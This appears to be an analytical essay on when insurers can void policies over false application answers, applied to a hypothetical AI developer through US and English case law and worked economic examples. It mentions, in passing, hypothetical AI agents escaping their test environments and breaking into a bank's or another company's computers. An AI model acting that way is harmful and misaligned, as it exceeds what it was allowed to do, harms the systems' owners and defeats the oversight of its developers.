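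Lando argues that when checking is cheap, a mild remedy with frequent checks can be better than a harsh remedy with rare ones. Both can deter liars, but the mild remedy does so by moving money from the buyer to the insurer, and competition leads insurers to return that money through lower premiums. The harsh remedy relies partly on making a cautious buyer fear ruin, which benefits nobody. When checks are expensive, the harsh remedy can be better, because the insurer can afford only a few checks and needs a severe penalty for the lies it finds.

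Frontier AI fits neither case well. Test results are an unreliable guide to what a model will do, which favours a lenient remedy, but checking them takes specialists and a great deal of computing, which favours a severe one. The outside testing and securely stored logs that an insurer might require could make checking less expensive, and so make a milder remedy more workable.

Dixit and Picard also asked who should have to prove whether a mistake was innocent. When proof would cost both sides the same, they put the burden on the insurer, because a buyer cannot insure against the cost of proving its innocence. They would shift the burden only if the buyer could supply the proof considerably more cheaply. An AI developer might well meet that condition, since it holds the emails and test records and can produce them. Bourgeon and Picard's *Insurance law and incomplete contracts* models an insurer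 that investigates how carefully the policyholder behaved, and it also found conditions in which the policyholder should bear the burden. English law leaves the burden with the insurer.

Buyers who worry about losing cover over an honest mistake may try to negotiate away the insurer's right to void the policy. In the mid-nineteenth century, an American life insurer responded to customers' fears by promising not to contest a policy for misrepresentation once it had been in force for a certain time. Such "incontestability" clauses are now common in American life insurance, though some make an exception for fraud. A developer with a similar clause could be more confident in its cover, but if the clause made no exception for fraud, the developer would also have much less to fear from lying.

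### Does honesty make the developer safer?

Insurance can make a company more careless because someone else pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout, who works for the AI insurer AIUC, weighs this against what insurers do to reduce losses, such as charging riskier customers more, monitoring them and refusing claims when they break the terms of a policy. If these efforts outweigh the moral hazard, insurance has a "net regulatory effect", meaning that it leads to less harm than if companies faced lawsuits uninsured. Trout thinks the potential for this is greatest where companies have poor incentives to begin with, and being judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages they would owe) is one of the main reasons they might.

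This depends on honest answers, because an insurer can't charge more for a risk it doesn't know about. Suppose Larkfield could repair the fault behind its near miss, reducing its chance of a total loss from 2% to 1.2% and its proper premium from $10 million to $6 million. If it had to tell the truth, it would spend up to $4 million on the repair. But if it could lie instead, it would spend no more than the lie would cost. The table shows the most a risk-neutral Larkfield would pay for the repair.

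| Larkfield's situation | If it can pay $400 million | If it has only $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $3.2 million | $0.8 million |
| Insured, and unable to lie | $4 million | $4 million |
| Insured, and able to lie, with q at 30% | $2.4 million | $0.6 million |
| Insured, and able to lie, with q at 70% | $4 million | $1.4 million |

Insurance makes both versions of Larkfield less careful than they would be without it when q is 30%, and more careful when q is 70%. It could improve the poorer company most, raising its spending on care from $0.8 million to $4 million, but the threat of losing cover achieves less than a fifth of that increase. Even if the insurer were certain to catch a lie after a loss, this company would spend only $2 million.

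To get the rest of the benefit from a judgment-proof developer, an insurer has to discover the developer's true risk before selling the policy. Trout proposes that governments require cover for catastrophic risks in a way that encourages a specialised insurer to form, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. Such an insurer would have a strong reason to develop its own ways of testing models. If developers owned it, they would also share the cost when one of them got cheap cover with a false answer, and their engineers would know what questions to ask.

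## What happened when insurers acted on false answers?

Whether Larkfield profits from a lie depends heavily on q, the chance that its insurer will discover it after a loss and successfully act on it. Nobody has measured q for AI developers. But American insurers have gone to court over false answers about passwords, taxes and harassment complaints, and Congress has investigated health insurers that cancelled almost 20,000 policies.

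### The firewall and the servers

International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Decatur, Illinois, with about 150 employees, applied to Travelers for cyber insurance in March 2022. In December 2020, hackers had used an administrator's username and password to attack the company with ransomware, which locks up a victim's data so that criminals can demand money. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reported that ICS told Travelers about this attack and said it had since improved its security.

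Travelers also asked whether ICS required multi-factor authentication for "administrative or privileged access". Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code sent to a phone. In a separate attestation, Travelers asked whether the requirement covered all internal and remote administrator access to ICS's devices and servers. ICS answered yes both times, and Travelers issued a policy with a $1 million limit from 4 April.

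In May, attackers got into ICS's servers and installed ransomware. Travelers investigated and concluded that ICS had been using multi-factor authentication only for its firewall, which filters traffic entering the network. Reed Smith (2022) reports that Travelers denied the claim before suing. On 6 July, Travelers asked a federal court to void the policy, arguing that it would never have issued the policy if it had known the truth.

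The lawsuit lasted seven weeks. Insurance Journal reported that on 26 August the two companies told the court they had agreed to rescind the policy from its inception. ICS gave up cover for all past, present and future claims, and each side paid its own legal costs.

No judge ruled on whether ICS's answers were false, so the case sets no precedent, and Travelers might have lost. *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*, an article for business owners by the law firm Taft, points out that the first question never mentioned servers. The attestation did, but a password plus a server-room badge could arguably count as two factors. The signers also certified the answers only to the best of their knowledge and belief. Under Illinois case law, an insurer that accepts such wording must prove that the applicant knew or believed the answers were false, even though the state's statute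 would otherwise let it rescind over an honest mistake.

An AI developer's lawyers could ask for the same few words above the signature. ICS may have settled quickly because Travelers was right, or because a trial could have used up much of the $1 million. A developer with $400 million at stake would have far more reason to fight and would be less likely to settle as fast.

### Cottage Health

Cottage Health, which runs hospitals in and around Santa Barbara, California, completed a yes-or-no "Risk Control Self Assessment" when it applied to Columbia Casualty for cyber insurance. Columbia Casualty's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment, Rescission and Reimbursement* (2016) reproduces the answers. Cottage said it replaced factory default settings, checked for security patches every week and installed them within 30 days. It also said it reassessed threats every year, could detect unauthorised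 access, and audited the outside firms that handled sensitive information. Columbia issued a policy with a $10 million limit, starting on 1 October 2013.

According to a class action that patients later brought, the confidential records of about 32,500 people were open to anyone on the internet from 8 October until 2 December. Columbia's investigators traced the leak to a server that allowed anonymous access, which let Google's search engine find the records. Columbia alleged that Cottage had left these factory settings unchanged since it first installed the server's operating system. It also alleged that some of the software was so old that patches no longer existed, and that Cottage reviewed its security policies only every three years.

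Columbia nevertheless funded a $4.125 million settlement with the patients and spent more than $1 million on lawyers, investigators and notices to the people affected. It paid while reserving its right to recover the money from Cottage, and it sued in May 2015.

Columbia relied partly on misrepresentation, but it also had an exclusion for losses arising from any failure to "continuously implement" the controls described in the application. This exclusion could be more useful to an insurer than rescission. Columbia would have to connect the loss to a missing control, but would not have to prove that it would have refused the risk or charged more. The exclusion could also apply to a control that Cottage had when it signed the form and later dropped. If Larkfield's policy contained such a clause, a statement that its agents always run in isolated environments would have to stay true all year.

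A federal judge dismissed Columbia's suit in July 2015 because the policy required mediation or arbitration first, and Business Insurance (2015) noted that the ruling did not address the exclusion. Mediation failed in February 2016. Columbia sued again that May, asking the court to rescind the policy, and the court put the case on hold. Columbia was still appealing against the delay in September 2017, according to *insurer court erred in abdicating its duty to exercise and retain jurisdiction* (Mealey's, 2017).

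The following month, a state judge allowed Cottage to pursue a second insurer, which had sold it extra cover above Columbia's, for more than $4 million of its costs (Sistrunk, 2017, *Excess Insurer Must Face $4M Data Breach Coverage Suit*). Reports of the dispute appear to stop there, and it is unclear who finally bore the loss. Almost four years after the leak, no court had decided whether Cottage's answers were false.

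When an insurer pays a settlement and then tries to recover the money from the policyholder, the injured people get paid even if the policyholder lied. But how well the threat of having to repay deters lying then depends on how much the policyholder can repay. A developer with $100 million could not return a $400 million settlement, even if its insurer had a strong case.

### A tax audit that nobody mentioned

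The closest parallel to an undisclosed AI incident involves Call One, an Illinois telephone company that exempted some government and non-profit customers from certain taxes. In 2010 a potential customer told a Call One employee that these exemptions were improper. The employee checked with the state's revenue department, which agreed, and told a supervisor and other colleagues. Simpson Thacher's *Insurer Entitled To Rescission Of Policy Based On Material Misrepresentations* (2025) reports that the employee kept advertising the exemptions because he believed management wanted him to.

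In 2016 the City of Chicago began auditing Call One's taxes. Call One signed waivers of the legal time limit for claims against it in 2016, 2017 and 2018, at the city's request. In 2017 its chief financial officer separately discovered that the company had failed to pay taxes in other states. She told her fellow executives, and the company hired two tax advisory firms to resolve the problem.

Call One renewed its professional liability insurance with Berkley in June 2018. The form asked whether the status of any previously reported claims, losses or circumstances had changed. Call One had answered "No" in earlier years but left the space blank this time. According to Wiley's *Renewal Omission Proves Costly*, the application also asked whether the company was "aware of any fact, circumstance or situation" that might reasonably be expected to lead to a claim. Call One did not disclose the audit.

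A whistleblower had meanwhile sued Call One on the state's behalf over unpaid taxes. The court initially kept the suit secret, or "under seal", and it came to light after the state attorney general demanded documents in March 2019. Berkley paid for lawyers to deal with that demand but refused to cover the whistleblower's lawsuit, which Call One settled for $2.5 million. According to National Law Review's *Recent Decision Highlights the Importance of Avoiding Disclosure Pitfalls*, Call One then sued Berkley for refusing to pay, and Berkley counterclaimed to rescind the whole policy.

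Berkley brought that counterclaim four years after the renewal. The court held that Berkley had not waited too long, because it had not known about Call One's tax problems when it renewed the policy and had acted promptly once it learned of them. In September 2025 the court let Berkley rescind the policy without a trial. Call One argued that it had never admitted wrongdoing in the audit, but the judge replied that the audit rested on an allegation of unpaid tax. The fact that the audit had not led to the whistleblower's lawsuit did not help Call One either.

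The court also concluded that, without rescission, the policy would have covered the lawsuit. Call One therefore lost a claim it would otherwise have won, because of an audit that had not caused the lawsuit.

The court decided that the audit was material by asking whether a reasonably careful and intelligent person would have reconsidered the premium after learning of it, and found that anyone would. Berkley's underwriter had testified that he relied on the application, but the court said that such a general statement was not enough by itself. An Illinois court could easily find it material that an AI agent broke into another company's computers. Whether it was material that a model scored 94 when the danger threshold was 100 would be more open to dispute.

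The facts resemble Larkfield's in several ways. One employee had known since 2010 that the exemptions were improper but kept offering them. When executives learned of a different tax problem in 2017, they treated it as something for specialists to fix. Outsiders had started asking questions, but nobody had yet made a claim that the policy covered. A developer could be in much the same position if a regulator had formally asked it about an escaped agent and it didn't mention this when its insurer asked about circumstances that might lead to a claim. Such a general question would also cover episodes that a developer classes as research and leaves out of a list of "security incidents".

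Call One was easier to prove, though. The financial officer who signed the renewal application had signed one of the tax waivers less than a year earlier, so there was no doubt about what she knew. At a frontier developer, the person who signs the form may never have heard of the incident, and the evidence may be in transcripts that nobody has read.

### Five policies and one old email

Mount Vernon Fire Insurance sold The Kelemen Company, a California business, five consecutive policies covering claims by employees. The application asked whether anyone had made an employment-related complaint or claim in the past five years against the company or any of its directors, officers or employees. The operations manager signed the 2018 form with the answer "No". But in July 2015, a former employee of another company had sued Tibor Kelemen, who used to run that company, for sexual harassment and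 wrongful termination. The question covered claims against him personally, including those involving a different employer.

Mount Vernon said it learned about the earlier lawsuit while defending Kelemen and his company in two new ones. It went to court in June 2023 and won in January 2024 without a trial. Kelemen's company lost all five policies and had to repay what Mount Vernon had spent on its defence.

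It then sued the insurance brokers who had prepared its applications. Emails that emerged in that case showed that Mount Vernon's parent company had refused to insure Kelemen's previous business in March 2015. Two weeks later, one member of the brokers' staff told another by email that the parent found the allegations against the owner "very disturbing". Mount Vernon's group had therefore known about the allegations three years before the 2018 application.

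Kelemen asked the court to reopen the case, but the judge refused (*Mount Vernon Fire Insurance Company v. The Kelemen Company Inc. et al*, US District Court for the Central District of California, 2025). The judge reasoned that the emails were older than the lawsuit, so they did not prove that anyone at the insurer knew about it, and that Mount Vernon did not have to connect applications that two different companies had made three years apart. In one of the emails, the operations manager had written that the previous business was buying insurance because of the allegations. The judge took this as confirmation that the manager knew the later answer was false.

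The judge relied mainly on a simpler rule, that in California an insurer can usually prove an answer was material by showing that it asked a specific question. This could solve one of an AI insurer's biggest problems. If the insurer asks Larkfield directly whether any model has acted outside its test environment, it may not need a long record of charging other developers more for such incidents to prove that the answer was material.

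The ruling also suggests that a developer should not rely on having told the truth elsewhere. Larkfield might publish an account of an incident, or describe it to another insurer in the same group, and later answer "No" on a form. It could argue that its insurer should have known, and a published report would support that argument better than an old email in an affiliate's files. But it would be taking a serious risk that it could have avoided by answering "Yes".

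### Searching for errors after people fell ill

Health insurers used the same power on a much larger scale. Before 2010, Americans who bought their own health insurance usually had to describe their medical history. Some insurers practiced post-claims underwriting, which meant accepting applicants quickly, collecting premiums, and examining the application and medical records only after someone made an expensive claim.

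The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Supplemental Information Regarding the Individual Health Insurance Market* (2009) describes what congressional staff found in about 116,000 pages of documents from three insurers and state regulators. The insurers reported rescinding 19,776 policies from 2003 to 2007 and saving about $300 million, or roughly $15,000 a policy.

| Insurer | Policies rescinded | Reported savings | Missing data |
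|---|---|---|---|
| WellPoint | 9,524 | $128.9 million | Some subsidiaries |
| Assurant | 8,520 | $151.6 million | None noted |
| UnitedHealth | 1,732 | $18.7 million | 2003 and 2004 |

The savings leave out the future medical bills that the insurers avoided, so the true benefit to them was larger.

A diagnosis alone could lead an insurer to review a patient's history. WellPoint had a list of more than 1,400 diagnosis codes that triggered a review, and Assurant had more than 2,000. Conditions that led to automatic investigations included leukaemia, ovarian cancer and being pregnant with twins. UnitedHealth used software that also factored in the cost of treatment, and told the committee that no single person at the company could explain how the software worked.

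Many of the errors these searches found were innocent or irrelevant. After doctors found a lump in a Texas woman's breast, one WellPoint company rescinded her policy because she had not disclosed osteoporosis. Assurant, then called Fortis, cancelled Otto Raddatz's cover while he was preparing for a stem-cell transplant for lymphoma, having found a five-year-old scan that showed gallstones and a weakened artery that his doctor had never mentioned to him. The insurer reinstated him only after the Illinois attorney general's office intervened.

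Employees had incentives to keep looking for grounds to rescind policies. A WellPoint manager received the top score of five in an annual review that credited her with saving $9,835,564 through rescissions. The head of WellPoint's consumer business told Congress that the company did not systematically reward staff for rescissions, and that rescissions were meant to stop fraud and material misrepresentation. But by then one of its subsidiaries had reversed about 4,000 rescissions and paid $25 million in penalties under two settlements with California regulators. Another insurer, Health Net, had based bonuses partly on meeting annual targets for cancelled policies.

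Some of the customers were businesses. According to testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2012), small groups as well as individuals could expect a new investigation if they made a large claim in their first year or two. In a 2010 statement carried by InsuranceNewsNet, Congressman Bart Stupak urged insurers to stop such rescissions before a federal ban took effect that September. The ban still allowed rescission for fraud or intentional misrepresentation.

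This is close to the behaviour Strauss's model predicts when courts are strict with buyers. It is also a poor way to encourage honesty. No penalty could have made Raddatz's application more truthful, because he could not have disclosed a condition nobody had told him about. Although a developer could have read its own transcripts, one that feared losing its cover over a transcript nobody had read would be in a similar position.

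### How common is rescission?

No reliable published figure seems to exist for how often insurers rescind commercial, cyber or liability policies. Even when Congress demanded the data for health insurance, only four states could say how many rescissions had taken place and only ten knew how many individual policies were in force, which was too little to calculate a national rate.

Lawyers and brokers disagree about how worried businesses should be. The law firm Taft says cyber insurers scour applications for false statements after large claims, and according to the National Law Review article, insurers often look back through many years of applications. Woodruff Sawyer, a broker, called the Cottage lawsuit a "red herring" and said it had seen cyber policies pay out very well. The law firms sell advice to worried policyholders and the broker sells policies, so each has a reason to hold its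 view.

Counting court cases would not show how often insurers act on false answers, because a policyholder may accept a refusal or a smaller payment without anyone outside hearing about it. The public knows about ICS because Travelers chose to sue.

None of the four business disputes involved a statement about an AI system. It is unclear whether any insurer had rescinded a policy over such a statement by December 2026, and a confidential settlement could easily have hidden a rescission. Illinois Lawyer Now's *Could your cyber insurance claim be denied because of an AI mistake* (2025) warned of insurers rescinding cyber policies over errors in applications, including AI-generated ones. But that warning concerns companies that use AI to fill in forms, not companies that misdescribe their models.

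### Did applicants become more truthful?

None of these cases shows that rescission made later applicants more honest. No one appears to have compared applicants' answers before and after a well-known rescission. A cyber insurer could do this by checking applicants' claims about multi-factor authentication against scans of their networks, and seeing whether false claims became less common after Travelers sued ICS.

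The disputes are a biased sample because they include only companies whose answers an insurer challenged. Companies that answered honestly for fear of losing cover would not appear in them. The cases still show that this threat often fails. ICS had just suffered a ransomware attack and had good reason to want its insurance to work, yet Travelers concluded that it had given false answers about a control that might have prevented another attack. ICS had disclosed the first attack, which suggests that a company may be frank about a memorable event but still describe its daily practices carelessly.

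The insurance industry has at least noticed these rulings. In PLUS's *Claims Made Bites* (2025), a broker drew lessons from the Kelemen case for an association of liability insurance specialists. He advised companies to involve senior executives and lawyers in their insurance applications instead of leaving the applications to operations managers. He also told underwriters to ask about claims at executives' former companies. Companies that follow this advice may find more of the facts they ought to disclose. But their lawyers may also teach them to qualify every answer with "to the best of our knowledge", which could protect their cover without telling the insurer anything more.

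## What stops an insurer from voiding a policy?

A policy is harder to void if the applicant wrote "to the best of our knowledge" above its signature. An insurer that discovers a false answer can face many other obstacles, and each one lowers q, the chance that a lie leaves Larkfield without cover after a loss. In the earlier $400 million example, honesty was the better financial choice only if q exceeded 50%.

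### Was the answer false?

Courts hold an insurer to the wording of its question. Miller Nash's *When the Application is the Risk (of Rescission)* describes a New York case in which an application asked about "any uncorrected fire code violations". The question had no verb, five witnesses understood it in five different ways, and the insurer could not rescind. AI safety terms are less settled than those in fire codes, so if a form asked about "loss-of-control events", Larkfield's engineers could honestly disagree about what the term means.

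*Let's Call the Whole Thing Off* (Borja, Cooper and colleagues, 2018) describes a dispute over a company that ticked "no" beside a statement that none of its people had reason to expect a claim, although it knew of a federal criminal investigation. A federal appeals court let the insurer rescind the policy because both sides had taken "no" to mean that nobody had reason to expect a claim. One judge dissented, arguing that "no" grammatically meant that somebody did, so the answer was true.

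The wording of the company's answer also matters. In *Medical Mutual v. Gnik* (2024), a Virginia clinic answered "no" when its insurer asked whether any employee had been the subject of a disciplinary investigation. The clinic knew that regulators had looked into whether one employee was practising without a licence, but said it knew no details. The appeals court upheld the rescission because the answer was false and unqualified. If the clinic had added "to the best of our knowledge", the insurer might have had to prove that the clinic knew the answer was false.

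The phrase "to the best of my knowledge" does not protect every sincere applicant, however. In a 1993 Virginia case, a man applying for life and health insurance denied that, to the best of his knowledge, he had ever had any "indication, diagnosis or treatment" for alcohol use. He later died of an alcohol-related illness. An expert testified for his estate that people who abuse alcohol often unconsciously deny it. The court held that this was irrelevant because the insurer had asked about diagnosis and treatment, not whether he thought he was an alcoholic.

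Proving what a company knew is harder when different people hold the facts. *Recent Developments in Rescissions of Directors and Officers Liability Policies* (Asadourian and Ross, 2017) describes a hypothetical bank whose finance chief tells an insurer that no takeover is "under consideration". He has certified his answers "after reasonable inquiry", but he is not on the board, which has just held two confidential meetings about a takeover. It is unclear whether he had to ask the board, whether the board would have had to tell him, and whether exploratory talks mean that a takeover was "under consideration". A developer that lets only a small team know about its strongest model could put the person who signs its insurance application in the same position.

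An insurer can sometimes void a policy even if the applicant gave no false answer on a form. In 2016 a federal appeals court considered a policy on a dry dock that had sunk. Instead of filling in a standard application, the owner had sent the insurer favourable documents and called sinking an event "of extremely low probability". It had left out engineers' warnings that the dock was unsafe and near the end of its useful life. The court held that this selective disclosure amounted to a misrepresentation. Larkfield would take a similar risk if it sent an insurer only its most reassuring safety reports.

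The insurer also needs evidence. Some American states require "clear and convincing" proof for rescission, while others require only that the insurer's case be more likely true than not. If Larkfield kept no logs of what its agents did, the insurer might fail under either standard. Trout notes that a company can reduce its liability by destroying records of its own negligence, which does nothing to prevent accidents.

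Insurers sometimes add to the shortage of evidence. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that the lawyers cyber insurers provide after a breach sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because the victims might use that record in court. The same record could have shown that the company's insurance application was false.

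### Would the truth have changed anything?

Once an insurer has shown that an answer was false, its underwriter becomes a crucial witness. The insurer's lawyers will ask what the underwriter would have done with the true facts and compare the reply with the company's written guidelines. Borja and colleagues point out that the underwriter may say the policy and price would have been exactly the same. Such testimony would normally end the attempt to rescind.

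This could be a common problem in AI insurance. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), insurance law professor Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff write that cyber insurers ask dozens of questions about encryption, passwords and software updates, but set prices mostly by revenue and industry. The questionnaires don't show whether a company has set up its safeguards properly, and few insurers have the expertise to find out. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to have even more trouble.

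Schwarcz and Wolff mainly worry that such pricing gives companies no financial reason to become safer. It also makes false answers harder to punish, as Zurich found in *Niramax* when its pricing method ignored a fact the waste company had not disclosed.

Some insurers have started to examine AI systems in detail, but Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports that technology companies can also buy a standard liability policy with an added AI clause, without an AI-specific assessment. In Insurance Business' *Your client's staff are pasting data into ChatGPT*, a British broker says that insurers have no consistent set of questions about how clients use AI. So brokers volunteer whatever they judge to be material. In New York or Illinois, where a buyer generally need not volunteer facts, an insurer that asked nothing would usually have no false answer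 to rely on.

The insurer must also rely on the right document. In 2004 a New York court dismissed an insurer's attempt to rescind directors' cover for Xerox over misstated accounts. According to *Insurer's Rescission Claim Dismissed Because of Failure to Establish Condition Precedent* (2005), the policy had not specifically incorporated those accounts. An Illinois appeals court reached a similar result in 2017 for a law firm that had given a false answer when it first bought its policy, then renewed twice before making a claim. The court held that each renewal was a new contract, so the old answer could not void the latest one. An insurer that lets Larkfield renew without answering the important questions again may therefore be unable to rely on the original answers.

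### How an insurer loses the right to rescind

An insurer that learns the truth must choose whether to end the policy or keep it. If it then acts as if the policy stands, it may lose the right to rescind. This is called waiver. A related doctrine, estoppel, prevents an insurer from going back on a position if the policyholder reasonably relied on that position to its detriment.

An appeals court held that Blue Shield, a California health insurer, had waited too long to rescind a patient's policy, even though she had concealed her breast cancer. She applied in February 2005, five days after doctors diagnosed it. Blue Shield discovered this in 2006 but only cancelled her policy for the future. It kept her premiums, assured her that she had been covered until then, and first claimed a right to rescind in 2008, after she sued. The court added that a claim for cancer surgery in April 2005 should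 have prompted an earlier investigation.

The easiest way for an insurer to waive its right to void a policy is to accept a premium. A New York life insurer sued to void the policy of a woman who had claimed a net worth of at least $35 million and turned out to own no property. During the lawsuit, the insurer warned her that the policy would lapse unless she paid another premium. She paid, and the insurer lost its case. The rules vary by state, and a federal court in Georgia treated rescission as a defence that an insurer cannot waive in this way.

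Missing a deadline can also stop an insurer from voiding a policy. In a dispute over a dead horse, one insurer missed Texas's 90-day deadline for notifying the policyholder, and argued that it was only refusing a claim, not rescinding the policy. The court held that the deadline applied anyway. Utah's limit is 60 or 120 days, depending on the circumstances, but a court there held that suspicion alone does not start the count. This would matter a great deal for AI, because an insurer might suspect a false answer on the day an agent breaks into a bank's computers, then need six months to understand the logs.

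English law has a similar doctrine called affirmation, which generally requires the insurer to have known both the facts and its right to avoid the policy. Insurers in both countries try to protect themselves by telling the policyholder in writing that they reserve their rights while they investigate. Such a letter is less convincing if the insurer then renews the policy. If Larkfield published a report on an escaped agent in August and its insurer renewed in September without asking any questions, the insurer could hardly claim that Larkfield had concealed the escape at that renewal.

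Meanwhile, the policyholder may need lawyers immediately. Law Journal Newsletters' *The Defense Must Go On* (2004) found that most courts that had recently considered the issue ordered the insurers of company directors to pay for the defence, and either rejected the insurers' rescission arguments or put off deciding them. Texas and some other states go further and do not let an insurer use rescission to escape a duty to defend. An insurer could spend millions defending Larkfield before a court decides whether Larkfield lied.

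An American insurer that refuses a claim without a reasonable basis can also owe damages for bad faith, sometimes far beyond the policy limit. Insurance Journal (2006) reported a warning from Janice Rizzo, who ran professional liability claims at St. Paul Travelers, that an insurer that rescinds wrongly risks a bad-faith lawsuit as well as the original claim. English insurers face a milder threat. Since 2017 they have owed damages for unreasonably late payment, but not merely for withholding payment while they dispute a claim on reasonable grounds.

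### Directors who keep their cover

A policyholder can also negotiate for the insurer to give up its right to rescind. This is most common in directors' and officers' insurance, which typically has three parts for a listed company. Side A pays directors when their company is unable or not allowed to, for instance because it is bankrupt. Side B reimburses the company when it pays on their behalf, and Side C covers the company itself when investors sue.

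Without terms that protect innocent people, one person's lie can void everyone's cover. At the internet company Homestore, an officer who knew of false statements signed the application. Troutman's *California Insurance Material Misstatements in Financial Statements Warrant Rescission* (2005) reports that innocent directors lost their cover too, because under its terms the whole policy was void if a signer knew of such statements. The court observed that other policies on the market would have protected them.

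Those policies contain a severability clause, which stops one insured person's false statement from voiding the others' cover. Full severability treats the application as a separate one for each person. Partial severability makes an exception for what certain people knew, usually top executives or whoever signed the application.

Large buyers began to insist on such terms after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Congress responded in 2002 by making chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' accounts. According to Asadourian and Ross, insurers asked for the certified accounts with each application and threatened to rescind if a company later corrected them. Directors also faced new penalties, so they wanted cover that would survive a colleague's fraud. In 2017, Asadourian and Ross wrote that new policies for directors "almost always contain a nonrescindable feature".

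Two quoted policy forms give the executive who signs the application different incentives. Under an AIG form from 2013, nothing can void Side A, the last layer of personal protection, once the company has paid the premium. A chief executive who knowingly signed a false application would endanger the company's cover but not their own cover under Side A. Under a Hartford form, the insurer cannot rescind Side A either, but anyone who knew the true facts loses their own cover under it. The Hartford wording therefore gives the signer a much stronger personal reason to be honest, but also a reason to avoid learning the true facts.

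Suppose Larkfield's head of research knows that an agent escaped, but the chief executive and finance chief do not. An operations manager who also doesn't know signs an application that denies the escape, and investors later sue Larkfield. Larkfield would keep its Side C cover under either form, because nobody whose knowledge counts against the company knew about the escape. The D&O Diary (2010) advises companies to keep this group as small as possible, preferably just the chief executive, finance chief and general counsel. For an AI developer, such a small group could reward poor internal reporting. An insurer that wanted candour would add the heads of research and safety.

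Some insurers agree to a narrower penalty: only people who knew a statement was false lose cover, and only for claims related to that statement. This is fairer to the people who didn't know, but it makes lying less risky. If Larkfield hid an escaped agent from its insurer and investors then sued over something unrelated, even the executives who lied would be covered.

Severability may not preserve cover for a claim that arises from the undisclosed fact. Many applications contain a "prior knowledge" exclusion, which removes cover for claims connected with anything the applicant knew about but didn't disclose. Borja and colleagues note that severability clauses often protect innocent people from rescission but not from this exclusion.

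Even before non-rescindable terms became common, Baker and Griffith concluded in *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007) that directors' insurance did little to control moral hazard, and so weakened the discipline that shareholder lawsuits impose on managers. Removing the threat of rescission can only make that problem worse. The separate liability policy that would pay a hospital for harm done by Larkfield's model need not contain any of these terms, but a developer with enough bargaining power could ask for them.

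### Keeping the customer

An insurer with good legal grounds for voiding a policy may still prefer not to. In a soft market, when insurers have plenty of capital and compete hard for business, they cut prices and loosen terms. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (2026) reports that AIG, Berkley and an industry body that drafts standard wording had all filed AI exclusions for use in American policies. People in the market said they did not often see insurers use them, partly because buyers could get broader cover elsewhere. An insurer that fears losing customers over an exclusion will probably also worry about getting a reputation for voiding policies.

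Brokers add to this pressure because they influence where many clients buy insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff expect brokers and clients to push for quick, undemanding assessments of AI risk, as they have in cyber insurance. Borja and colleagues, who include a broker at Aon, recommend several ways for brokers to protect clients, such as getting the insurer to agree not to use the application to rescind the policy. If a dispute arises anyway, the broker can use its leverage to seek a favourable reading of the application.

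The value of a large customer probably matters most in small disputes. If an insurer makes $2 million a year from Larkfield, it might well overlook a doubtful answer to avoid a fight over a $3 million claim, but it would not give up a good defence to a $400 million claim to keep that business.

For a loss that large, the insurers may have trouble agreeing. Companies usually buy very large limits through a programme shared by several insurers. Suppose ten insurers each cover $40 million of Larkfield's $400 million. A single insurer covering the whole amount would find a $5 million review of Larkfield's records worthwhile if the review had more than a 1.25% chance of letting it void the policy. One of the ten, paying for the review alone, would need more than a 12.5% chance. They could split the bill, but some might want to keep Larkfield's other business, and one might already have waived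 its right to void the policy by accepting a premium.

Most such disputes would probably end in a settlement. Suppose the insurers find a false answer and have a 40% chance of voiding the whole programme in court, and each side would spend $20 million on a trial. On average, a trial would cost the insurers $260 million, including $240 million paid to Larkfield, which would keep $220 million after its own legal costs. Both sides should therefore prefer any settlement between $220 million and $260 million to a trial.

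If they settled in the middle, Larkfield would give up 40% of its claim, which is less than the 50% needed to make honesty more profitable than lying. The risk of bad-faith damages would help Larkfield further. If the insurers thought losing in court would carry a one-in-four chance of owing another $200 million, the middle of the range would rise to $270 million. Larkfield would then give up only 32.5%, even though the insurers had already discovered the lie.

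Schwarcz and Wolff think this kind of competition will keep AI insurers from doing much for safety. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that the outcome depends on how the market is organised. He agrees that it will not go well without government help, but notes that cyber insurers have begun to scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on annual questionnaires, and that they now broadly agree on some required safeguards.

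His best evidence comes from nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers has a monopoly on some compulsory cover, employs nuclear engineers and inspects power plants. But in a competitive market, an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a cheaper rival.

The single specialised insurer that Trout wants for frontier developers would be much better able to punish false answers. It could compare Larkfield's file with every other frontier developer's, and show that it had charged more to developers that reported an escaped agent. No broker could threaten to move Larkfield to a competitor. If the insurer were a mutual, though, Larkfield would be one of only a few owners, and the others might be lenient in case they needed the same leniency later.

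Trout also argues that even crudely set premiums can restrain the industry as a whole, because they rise as companies grow. That may be true, but it would not help an insurer prove that a particular lie changed a developer's premium. Schwarcz and Wolff have the stronger case on that question, at least until AI insurers routinely base premiums on what developers tell them.

### What happens to the people who were harmed?

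When an insurer voids a liability policy, the people who lose most may be injured third parties who had no part in the application. If Larkfield had only $100 million and lost its cover after a $400 million loss, the injured people would go without at least $300 million. Borja and colleagues explain that American courts generally allow rescission even when it hurts third parties, with a few exceptions.

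The main exception is compulsory motor insurance. In 1996 the Kentucky Court of Appeals said that courts in states with compulsory cover refused "without exception" to let an insurer defeat an injured third party's claim by rescinding the policy. In Britain, under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a motor insurer generally has to pay a court judgment in favour of an injured person even if the driver lied to get the policy. It can then recover from the driver any amount the policy itself did not require it to pay. Until 2019 an insurer could sometimes avoid paying by getting a court to declare the policy void after the crash, but now it must have obtained that declaration before the crash.

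The table shows how four rules apply to the poorer Larkfield after a $400 million loss, assuming the insurer proves the lie and Larkfield has no other creditors. For proportionate reduction, Larkfield is also assumed to have paid 60% of the proper premium.

| Rule | Injured people receive | Larkfield loses | Insurer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer voids the policy | $100 million | $100 million | Nothing |
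| Proportionate reduction | $340 million | $100 million | $240 million |
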